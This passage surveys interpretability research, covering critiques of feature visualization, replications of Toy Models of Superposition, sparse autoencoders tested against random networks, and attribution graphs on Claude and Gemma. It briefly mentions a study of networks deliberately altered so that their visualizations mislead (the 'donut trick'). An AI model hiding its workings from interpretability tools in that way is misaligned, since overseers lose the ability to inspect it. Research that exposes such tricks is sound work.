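Much of the defense was in print before the critics published. The 2017 article warned about single images, and it also showed a neuron whose pictures include cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues returned to this neuron in 2020 and called such mixed neurons a major challenge to their program. (Later work has made some progress with them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating overlapping features, and finds that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features.)

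The essay also offers a reply to the experiments on people. It argues that interpretability can work like a natural science, in which researchers make falsifiable claims about a network. For instance, researchers who understand a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. By that standard, asking online workers to guess a neuron's preference from nine pictures is a weak test of a claim about that neuron.

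This reply is convincing for the curve detectors. The evidence for them would hold up without the optimized images, because the drawn curves, rotated photographs and hand-set weights test the same claim in other ways. This kind of investigation would also expose the donut trick, because photographs that activate the altered neuron show feathers, and anyone who read the weights would find the added circuit.

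But few neurons received this much study. The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. For most other neurons, readers had only optimized images and photographs, which *Curve Detectors* calls "collectively strong evidence of what a neuron does". The human tests suggest more caution, since combining the two kinds of image gave no clear benefit on the patch task.

*Zoom In* also overstates what a picture can establish. It says that feature visualization shows a causal link because everything in the image was put there to increase the activation. But according to the 2017 article, optimizing several images to differ from one another can add unrelated details such as eyes, and regularization affects everything in the picture. The optimized image activates the neuron, but not every visible part of it necessarily helps.

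### What browsing the images could reveal

Because the authors published every channel, a sceptic could look beyond the examples they highlighted and find neurons whose pictures made no sense. This gallery comes closer to passing Victor's test than one where the author picked every example. It also let critics check for cherry-picking. Borowski and colleagues compared neurons the 2017 article had singled out as easy to interpret with neurons chosen at random. People did slightly better on the selected ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the critics' evidence favors the authors on this point.

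Browsing the gallery couldn't show how well readers understood the images, because the gallery had no right answers to compare with their guesses. An interactive page could have provided right answers by asking readers to choose between two photographs before it revealed the activations. The Tübingen group did essentially this in its laboratory. Readers also couldn't tell from the finished pictures how the network processed them. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues had to run the pictures and photographs through the network and compare the activations layer by layer.

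The critics still depended on the authors' openness. They made their test images with the published method, and they thank Olah or his coauthor Ludwig Schubert for answering questions, in some cases on Distill's public chat channel.

### Better pictures

Researchers have kept improving the images. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that older methods gave repetitive, hard-to-read pictures on modern networks. Their program makes the activations inside the network resemble those that real images produce, rather than pushing one activation as high as possible. In a user study, people found the results easier to understand. But because the program relies on real images, it may also copy things that only accompany a feature, such as the grass behind an animal. Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this by giving more weight to the activations that contribute to the chosen neuron.

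Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that strongly activating photographs are biased too. If a researcher counts every photograph above some threshold, most will be only just above it, and a small change in the threshold can change the apparent meaning of the feature. They propose drawing examples from all natural images, with a preference for high activations:

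q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(β × s(x))

Here p(x) is how common an image is, s(x) is its activation and β is the strength of the preference. If β is 1, an image with an activation of 3 gets about 7.4 times as much extra weight as one with an activation of 1. Zhou and colleagues produce such images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. This brings back the problem the 2017 article described, because some of the realism comes from the generator rather than the network under study.

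More readable pictures can also make people too confident. In their main study, Colin and colleagues showed people optimized images, photographs and heatmaps of features from six recent networks. Some participants clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new photograph, while others described it in words and rated their confidence. People were most confident about features from DINOv2, a widely used network from Meta, yet those features ranked last for click accuracy and for agreement between descriptions. The study can't separate the effect of the optimized images from that of the other displays, but it shows that people's confidence about a feature is a poor guide to whether they understand it.

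The Tübingen group published its first test almost three years after the 2017 article, and the paper on deceptive networks followed in June 2023. The critics found these weaknesses by running new experiments with the published method, not by studying the published pictures. The article's page still includes its original warnings and invites readers to report mistakes on GitHub. But it lists no corrections and links to none of these studies, so readers won't find the evidence there that ordinary photographs often work better.

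## Toy Models of Superposition: replications published with the paper

Elhage, Hume and colleagues arranged outside tests of *Toy Models of Superposition* before publishing it, whereas outside tests of feature visualization came only years after Distill's article. The paper tried to explain neurons that respond to several unrelated things, like the one whose pictures had included cats, foxes and cars. It appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread in September 2022 with other researchers' replications and comments on the same page, a format inspired partly by Distill's 2019 discussion.

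### More features than dimensions

The outputs of a layer of m neurons form a point in m-dimensional space, which has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. A network that gives each feature its own perpendicular direction can therefore store up to m features and read each one back without disturbing the others. Superposition means storing more features than dimensions, in directions that overlap. When one feature is active, a readout of an overlapping feature picks up some of its signal. Researchers call this interference.

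Interference does little harm if features are sparse (rarely active), because overlapping features are then seldom active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. But if all three features are equally active, their directions cancel out. The layer then produces the same output as when no feature is active, so no later step can distinguish the two cases.

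A neuron that responds to several features doesn't prove that a network uses superposition. If a layer stores two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features even though the features don't overlap. To show superposition directly, Elhage and colleagues needed a network whose features they already knew.

### The toy model

They invented the features and trained a very small network to compress and restore them:

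x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is a list of n feature values. The weights W squeeze them into m numbers, and the same weights in reverse (Wᵀ) expand these back into n outputs. The bias b adds a constant to each output. Every input is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by how important the researchers declared each feature to be:

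loss = sum over features of importance × (x − x′)²

The baseline was the same network without the ReLU. It never gains from superposition, so it keeps only the most important features, one per dimension, and drops the rest. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored extra ones, at first in opposed pairs that shared a dimension and later in more complicated arrangements.

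To describe these arrangements, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

dimensionality of feature i = |Wᵢ|² ÷ sum over all j of (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the feature's direction in the compressed space, and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. Each member of an opposed pair gets 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = ½, and each corner of the triangle gets 1 ÷ (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at the fractions for pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. "Toy Models of Superposition" says this seemed "too elegant to be true" and was quite likely, at least in part, a peculiarity of the toy model.

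### Two features in one dimension

The paper's smallest experiment compresses two features into one number. For each combination of sparsity and relative importance, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks, discarded the worst and mapped the average result. They compared this map with a calculation for three "natural" solutions: keep only one feature, keep only the other, or store both with the opposite weights 1 and −1. Both maps showed sharp boundaries between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. The researchers called this sharp change a phase change and the maps phase diagrams.

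Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a version of this case exactly and found a fourth solution, with two similar weights. The simplified calculation below is this reference's own. It assumes no bias and two equally important features. Each feature x is active with probability p and, when active, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the average of x² is p/3.

- **One feature dropped.** The network restores the other perfectly, so the loss is p/3.
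- **Opposed weights (1, −1).** The outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). They are wrong only if both features are active, which has probability p², and then each is off by the smaller input. The square of the smaller of two such random numbers averages 1/6, so the loss is 2 × p²/6 = p²/3.
- **Equal weights (1/√2, 1/√2).** Both outputs are (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the summed squared error is (x₁ − x₂)²/2. This averages 1/12 when both features are active and 1/6 when only one is. The loss is p²/12 + p(1 − p)/3.

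| Probability p that a feature is active | One dropped | Opposed weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.190 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.270 | 0.098 |

Opposed weights are best for sparse features, but equal weights work better once p exceeds 4/7. A network with equal weights cannot distinguish the two features, so it outputs their average for both, which is why McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. He also noted that the best weights may differ somewhat from the paper's round numbers. In this example, scaling up the opposed weights together to their best length raises the crossover only slightly, to about 0.58.

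Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realized this solution was possible without correlated features. In their own experiments, a network with too little capacity had merged two features into one, but those features always occurred together.

The calculation may explain why independent features can merge too. The inputs are never negative, so their averages are above zero, and a network without a bias has to use its weights to reproduce those averages. Equal weights do this well. But the paper's model has a bias. Suppose the weights are 1/√2 and −1/√2, and each output gets a bias of p/2, the average input. Before the ReLU, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, which is what the equal-weight formula simplifies to. The ReLU then lowers the loss by raising negative outputs to zero, closer to the inputs. A bias can't improve on equal weights, because they already give the best estimate available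 from the sum of the inputs. Opposed weights therefore have a lower loss than equal weights at every p between 0 and 1.

At equal importance, the confused regime appears only because McGrath's model omits the bias. He said he had left it out, and his solution is correct for the model he solved. But neither his comment nor the reply discusses whether the regime also appears in the paper's model, so a reader could easily take it as evidence of an error in the original phase diagram.

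McGrath also found that the best weights change gradually in some places, which explained a blurry area of the diagram where the three phases meet. In some settings, the loss had two separate low points. He suggested that networks hopping between such points could explain the sudden jumps during training that "Toy Models of Superposition" describes.

### Which results depended on the model

Kshitij Sachan, a research intern at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replicated the basic plots, the phase diagrams and one of the geometry plots. He reported that the phase diagrams looked quite different with activation functions other than the ReLU. The authors replied that Redwood's analysis had "significantly advanced" their understanding of the phase change.

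The full results appeared the next month in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022). The paper compares the original model with Redwood's, which has to compute a sum of squares with too few neurons, and tries three activation functions in each. The diagram for Redwood's model kept the same general shape with all three functions, which is a milder conclusion than Sachan's comment suggests, but other details depended on the model or the function. With six features in three dimensions, for example, the original model put a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This didn't happen with six features in five dimensions, or in Redwood's model.

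In Redwood's model, whether features can share dimensions depends on kurtosis, a measure of how much rare, extreme values dominate a distribution. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Features of medium importance can share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3; otherwise, the best network either ignores a feature or gives it a whole dimension. For inputs spread evenly around zero and active with probability p, the kurtosis is 9/(5p), so sharing can help only if p is below 0.6.

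The triangles and pentagons replicated less well. In Redwood's model, all the shared features formed one large group without such shapes. Toy Models of Superposition had correctly suggested that the geometry might be partly specific to its own model. The basic trade-off, in which storing more features causes more interference, appeared in both models.

Toy Models of Superposition reports that when a network packed its features efficiently, the fractions of a dimension that each feature took up seemed to add up to the number of dimensions. Fred Zhang, a PhD student at Berkeley, explained this by connecting the fractions to leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each row contributes to a matrix. Leverage scores always add up to the matrix's rank.

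In another comment, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer challenged the idea that avoiding superposition must have a major drawback. They gave toy networks enough neurons to keep features apart and changed the training. In the resulting networks, each neuron represented a single feature, and they concluded that, at least in some limits, there may be no drawback.

### Why checking was easy

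Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI found the results "surprisingly easy to replicate" and reproduced plots from three parts of the paper. Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute reproduced some of the key graphs. Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student in Tübingen, repeated the basic results and one whole later section and got identical findings. In spring 2024, the blogger keltin13 (2024) set out to replicate every plot and published the notebook.

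The setup fits in a few lines, anyone can generate the data, and the networks are small enough to train with little computing power. A replicator can compare the stored features with the true ones, without having to judge whether a neuron detects curves. The smallest case is simple enough to solve on paper, as McGrath did.

Elhage and colleagues provided notebooks for some of the main diagrams, but the outside researchers they thanked for early replications wrote their own code from the description in an early draft. This makes the agreement more convincing, because a bug in the original code wouldn't have carried over. Elhage and colleagues said the OpenAI replication reassured them that their more surprising findings weren't due to a quirk or bug.

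Some results were not simple to reproduce, because networks with only two hidden dimensions often settled on poor solutions. The authors therefore trained each one several times and kept the best. For one set of diagrams, they trained 1,000 networks for each example and displayed the one with the lowest loss. Someone who followed the equations but trained a single network might well have got a messier picture. The paper gave these details, which helped make its description exact enough to replicate.

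The commenters were mostly sympathetic. The authors had invited several outside researchers they had already discussed preliminary results with, and many comments describe follow-up work the paper inspired. Schiefer was an author of the paper, and two other authors contributed their own comment. Their involvement doesn't weaken a plot that someone else reproduced from scratch, but the group was less adversarial than the one Distill assembled in 2019, when Goh and Nakkiran began as sceptics. None of the printed comments argues that the toy model might be a poor guide to real networks.

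### The step to real networks

Checking the toy model more thoroughly can't show whether its results hold in real networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". It presented superposition itself as likely to carry over, but the geometry and the jumps during training as much less certain. Its evidence was that the toy model's behaviour resembled what researchers had seen in larger networks. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, January 2023) added that the original study was limited to networks trained on unlimited fresh data, so those networks couldn't memorize their examples.

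Two of the comments involved more realistic networks. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge recovered nearly all the features in a toy dataset with a sparse autoencoder, but got inconclusive results on a small language model. Neel Nanda studied a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Other researchers had failed to read the board from it with a linear method, which seemed to count against the assumption that networks store features as directions. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, had suggested that the model might be using different features, and Nanda confirmed this. The model represented each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white, and a linear method could read that. This was a real test of the assumption about directions, but it didn't show that the model stored more features than it had dimensions.

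*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, by Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), is the most direct attempt to connect the toy model to large language models. In their version of the toy model, if a network stores all its features in superposition, the loss falls roughly as 1/m, where m is the network's width. They also examined four families of openly available language models, treating each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature. The models' final layers have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between tokens fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1.

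This is encouraging for the toy model, but weaker evidence than it looks. With so many more tokens than dimensions, some overlap was unavoidable, and randomly chosen directions also have an average squared overlap of about 1/m, so the overlaps alone can't show that training arranged the tokens as it arranged the toy features. Liu and colleagues also had to assume that the loss caused by limited depth shrinks at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis didn't measure the intermediate layers, where most of the features that interest interpretability researchers would be, and that the cause of the falling loss hasn't been established.

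The prediction applies only to sufficiently wide networks. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the original toy model on 10,000 interchangeable features, with about 50 active at a time. Narrow networks stored some features and dropped the rest, and their loss fell slowly as width increased. Above a critical width, networks stored every feature, and their loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width. The critical width is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

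Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of internet text. Words that often appear together got directions that reinforced each other, so interference helped the network restore them. The 2022 paper had reported that networks tend to use this arrangement when they can't keep correlated features separate, but its main explanation treats interference as noise. Prieto and colleagues conclude that this explanation is incomplete for realistic data.

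People who build toy models can also misinterpret them. Elhage and colleagues showed that a network with 40 neurons could approximate the absolute values of more than 40 sparse inputs, so it could compute in superposition as well as store features in it. According to Shi and colleagues, Braun and others reported a similar effect in 2025. Their 50-neuron network had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs, and it did better than a baseline that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the others. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) attributes the advantage to accidental mixing of the inputs in the answers the network had to learn. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

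This doesn't refute the 2022 experiment, which used a different setup. Shi and colleagues also describe Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's follow-up without the mixing. With ordinary squared error, the network again handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. When the researchers penalized large errors more heavily, the network learned to share neurons among inputs, using 5 to 7 for each. So whether a small network computes in superposition can depend on how researchers score its errors, which makes it risky to assume that a large one does.

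Anthropic's later paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) credits the toy paper only with showing that superposition occurs "in at least some situations". Shi and colleagues write that nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained network's neurons comes from superposition rather than other causes, such as rotated directions or chance during training. They also found no direct test of one of the toy paper's clearest predictions, that there should be less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each input.

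McGrath found the equal-weight solution with algebra, and Redwood found the influence of the activation function by training new networks. Both worked from an early draft, so readers had these results from the start instead of waiting years for a rebuttal. However, the results appear in the comments near the end, and the main text still lists only three natural ways to store two features in one dimension. The page doesn't link to any of the work from 2025 and 2026 on whether the toy model describes real networks.

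## Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs: what browsing showed and what needed new experiments

If a network stores its features in overlapping directions, as *Toy Models of Superposition* suggested, researchers have to find those directions before they can read anything from them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for them in a small language model and put every feature they found on web pages that anyone could browse.

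### A dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to take the first network's activations apart and rebuild them. It has a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the layer has neurons, and describes each set of activations as a mixture of a few of them:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a direction in the dictionary, b is a constant, and each f is a number, never negative, for how active that feature is. An encoder calculates the f values and a decoder holds the directions. Training minimizes

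loss = average of [|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)]

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of x and λ is the price of using features. Suppose λ is 0.1. One feature with an activation of 3 that leaves a squared error of 0.2 costs 0.5. Ten features whose activations add up to 8 and leave no error cost 0.8, so training favors the single feature.

The training formula rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, but it doesn't measure whether those features are meaningful. People interpret each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active and deciding what they have in common.

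Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on its activations and focused on one with 4,096.

### What readers could browse

For each feature, the interface shows passages of text at several levels of activation, the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely to come next, and how switching the feature off changes the model's predictions. Readers can search the features or put them in random order, so they aren't limited to the examples the authors chose. A map of the features is also included, but it was made with UMAP, so its distances need the same caution that Distill's readers had learned to apply to t-SNE.

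One prominent example is a feature for Arabic script. Only 0.13 percent of the training tokens were in this script, but they made up 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 percent of those on which its activation was above 5. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic feature's. No single neuron matched the feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of languages.

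"Towards Monosemanticity" admits to cherry-picking such features because they were easy to test. To assess more typical ones, Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored 412 samples from features and neurons for interpretability, without knowing which were which. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis.

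Neurons are a reasonable baseline for the claim that features are easier to understand, but they can't rule out that the features describe the text and not anything the model learned from it. Bricken and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. They shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model learned in training, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the scrambled network. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The rest seemed arbitrary, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. They also published the scrambled network's features and invited readers to check.

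Readers could make the comparison only because the authors had trained the second autoencoder. Suppose 90 percent of a trained network's features look meaningful (the percentages here are invented). A meaningful-looking feature is good evidence that training produced something if only 10 percent would look meaningful in an untrained network, but hardly any evidence if 85 percent would. Someone who browses all 4,096 features can measure the trained network's percentage very precisely without learning anything about the untrained network's.

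### Networks that had learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of baseline on larger models. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with versions with random weights by training sparse autoencoders on all of them.

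Nobody can read tens of thousands of features by hand, so Heap and colleagues used automatic scoring. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to judge whether the words marked in new passages are the right ones. The score is the chance that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

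In the smaller models, the trained versions did better than the random ones. In the largest, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. A random network can have tidy features because a word like "tasks" enters the network as the same list of numbers each time it appears. Random weights scramble that list in much the same way each time, so a direction for "tasks" survives. Heap and colleagues confirmed this with a control that gave each occurrence of a word fresh random numbers, and the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

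The automatic descriptions made the random features sound more meaningful than they were. One feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its description was "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A reader who browsed only the descriptions would think the random network represented the concept of authority, and would have to look at the passages to see that they shared the string "Stark".

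Heap and colleagues also found a measure that did distinguish trained networks from random ones. They calculated the share of each feature's total activation that fell on each token, then the entropy of those shares. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds only to "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

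So the study doesn't show that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models, and its authors explicitly reject that reading. They cite work on chess in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They first circulated the paper as "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", but the later title attributes the problem to the scores, which is the better-supported claim.

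### Dictionaries that were partly random

Another doubt is whether sparse autoencoders find the right directions in a trained network. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compared learned features with baselines that included random directions. The learned features consistently scored higher for interpretability, especially in early layers. But they were active on fewer tokens than the baselines, which makes the scores harder to compare.

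Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder test by keeping only one part of the autoencoder at or near random values and training the rest. One version had a fixed random decoder, so the directions in its dictionary had no particular meaning. Another had a fixed random encoder, which determined in advance the kinds of input that would activate each feature. In the third, the decoder's directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting values. The table gives their main comparison.

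| What they measured | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well the features rebuild the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Whether the features fit automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features identify a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Whether editing features changes only the intended fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Differences this small are a concern for anyone who uses such scores to show that an autoencoder has found a network's real features. But the baselines are only partly random. An autoencoder with a random decoder still learns when each feature should be active, which is what the automatic descriptions describe.

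The third version could learn a lot about directions too. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. That still lets a direction reach a similarity of 0.6 with something perpendicular to its start. In the 2,304-dimensional space the researchers mainly studied, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far from chance. The result shows that the scores barely depend on getting the directions exactly right, which is a real problem for the scores, but it doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

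Like the toy-model researchers, Korznikov and colleagues built data with known features, putting 3,200 of them into 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of four popular designs rebuilt about two-thirds of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the features (3 of the 3,200, in one case). The fourth design, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active, recovered 99.9 percent. With a more realistic mixture of common and rare features, this design recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common.

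Browsing wouldn't reveal this failure either, because a gallery shows only the features an autoencoder found, not the ones it missed.

Practical tasks offer another baseline, because a simpler method can usually do the same job. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from such comparisons in 2025, and Korznikov and colleagues cite them among several findings that sparse autoencoders underperform in applications. A poor result on a task removes one of the better reasons for believing the features are right, but it doesn't prove they are wrong, since a correct description of a network may still work poorly as a tool.

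### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Their main tool is the attribution graph, a pruned diagram of which features influenced a particular output. They make one in four steps:

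1. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations, while a transcoder reads what goes into a layer and predicts what comes out. Theirs had 30 million features across all the layers and could send each feature's output to every later layer.
2. They run one prompt through a substitute model in which the transcoder replaces the neurons. The substitute borrows the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. "Error nodes" make up the difference wherever the transcoder's prediction is off.
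3. They calculate how much each active feature directly added to each later feature and to the output.
4. They remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

In the introductory example, the model completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas, another from Texas and "capital" to Austin, and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers tested this in Claude itself by suppressing the Texas features and activating ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

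Each case study comes with the interactive graph that the team used. Readers can click on a feature, see the texts that activate it and follow its connections in both directions. This helps them question the team's labels and groupings, which the team calls subjective. But every arrow in the graph describes the substitute model rather than Claude itself. Readers couldn't run the decisive test, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights.

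Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample", and they say that even in these they captured only a small part of what the model does. In a study of rhyming poems, they found the model preparing a rhyme before it began the line in only about half the poems. They treat each graph as a source of hypotheses to test by intervening in the original model.

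Readers could easily give the results of these interventions too much weight. The method holds the earlier layers at values the researchers set, so changes within those layers are guaranteed to match the direct effects in the graph. The researchers explain this in a note and say they rely most on the model's actual output. The output "Sacramento" is therefore much better evidence than a drop in an intermediate feature.

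### Tests on open models

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the method on a case where researchers already knew much of the answer. It used GPT-2 Small, an old open model that can complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna and others had identified neurons that do this by suppressing years before the starting year and promoting later ones.

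Goodfire trained its own transcoder and wrote its own code for building the graph. It found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study, so the replication largely succeeded. But the features were less tidy than the neurons. Some covered only a narrow range of years, and some had no obvious connection to the task. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

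The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" looked just like a greater-than detector, because in the passages that activated it most, it responded to the later years in lists of dates. Goodfire then varied the starting year across prompts and calculated which answers the feature promoted. It mostly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year was, so it would favor 1762 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature was active in many contexts but affected the answer only when the starting year was 1711.

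Goodfire couldn't explain the discrepancies. The calculation treats each feature in isolation, so it might miss corrections from other features. The team had also chosen its features from a single prompt, and averaging over many prompts might have given clearer results. Someone who had browsed only the text examples would have been confident but at least partly wrong about what the feature does in this task.

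Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software for making attribution graphs of open models. As a demonstration, they repeated the Dallas example on Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, and again found features for Texas. Before any intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44.1 percent. When they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10, "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3 percent, and "Austin" fell to 8.7 percent. The chart with these numbers uses a reworded version of the prompt. They also repeated another of the original findings. When they suppressed features for Spanish, the model finished a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in English.

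These results make it less likely that the original ones were specific to Claude. They aren't fully independent, because two of the four authors had worked on the Claude study and the project came out of an Anthropic fellowship. The interventions were also strong, and the demonstration doesn't compare them with equally strong changes to unrelated features. Hanna and colleagues also caution that attribution graphs often miss features that affect attention, because they take the attention patterns as given, and that the graphs can miss important mechanisms when much of the influence comes from error nodes.

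For readers, the software matters more than the two examples. On Neuronpedia, anyone can enter a prompt, get a graph of how Gemma-2 2B responds, and change the features to see what the model does, all without writing code. A sceptic can choose a prompt on which they expect the two-step story to fail. This comes much closer to passing Victor's test than a gallery of graphs the authors chose.

### The team's second thoughts

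In the summer of 2025, researchers at Anthropic published several notes about weaknesses in their own methods. They asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary remarks at a lab meeting.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, asks whether a transcoder computes its outputs in the same way as the layer it replaces. He thinks he had underappreciated how much changed when researchers moved from autoencoders, which only describe what the activations contain, to transcoders, which imitate a calculation. A transcoder can give the same results as the layer by a different method.

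His example is a layer that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It can do this exactly with two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Transcoders trained on this layer learned the right solution. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder added a feature that detected this whole input and produced the whole output at once. The output was correct, and the penalty on activations favors this solution because it uses one active feature instead of three.

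However, the transcoder misrepresents how the layer computes its outputs. The real layer's first output depends only on the first input, but when the repeated input appears, the transcoder's first output depends on all three inputs. A graph based on the transcoder would include connections that the layer doesn't have, and nobody could tell this from the graph, because the transcoder's outputs match the layer's.

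As a remedy, Olah proposes comparing how sensitive each output is to each input, in the layer and in the transcoder, and penalizing differences during training. In the toy example, this removed the memorized feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. He doesn't claim it will work in large models, where he suspects a perfect match would be undesirable because superposition blurs the sensitivities.

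*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that in a toy model with known logic, transcoders of the kind used on Claude could replace a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same results. If this also happens in language models, the shortcut from Dallas to Austin may be partly an artifact of the transcoder. The Texas step is less suspect, because the bias is towards hiding intermediate steps and the swap to California worked in Claude itself.

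The other problem is the connections between features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that if features overlap, the connections between them must overlap too, so many of the connections a researcher calculates are side effects that do nothing useful for the model. They trained toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, where they could identify the side effects by removing each connection and checking whether the network got worse.

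The results resembled charts that readers had been able to browse since 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the chart for the Hebrew feature has a large hump of tokens whose connection to the feature is near zero and a small group, mostly Hebrew characters, with strong connections. The 2023 paper had already suggested that humps like this were interference, so the note supports an old suspicion. A reader can ignore the hump for the Hebrew feature, but for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, a reader can't separate the useful connections from the interference by size because the two overlap.

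The team had worried about interference since before the 2022 toy-model paper. During the work on *Towards Monosemanticity*, Joshua Batson plotted the connections in one model against those in a second model trained from a different random start. The strong connections agreed, while those in the hump were much less consistent, which Batson pointed out might be a sign of interference. The plot did provide evidence of this weakness, but the team had to train another network to make it.

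Olah and colleagues think interference may be the main obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than on one prompt. They had designed attribution graphs largely to avoid it. Testing every connection in a full-size model is infeasible, because 30 million features make about 900 trillion pairs. They tried several shortcuts for finding the useful connections and got promising results in toy networks.

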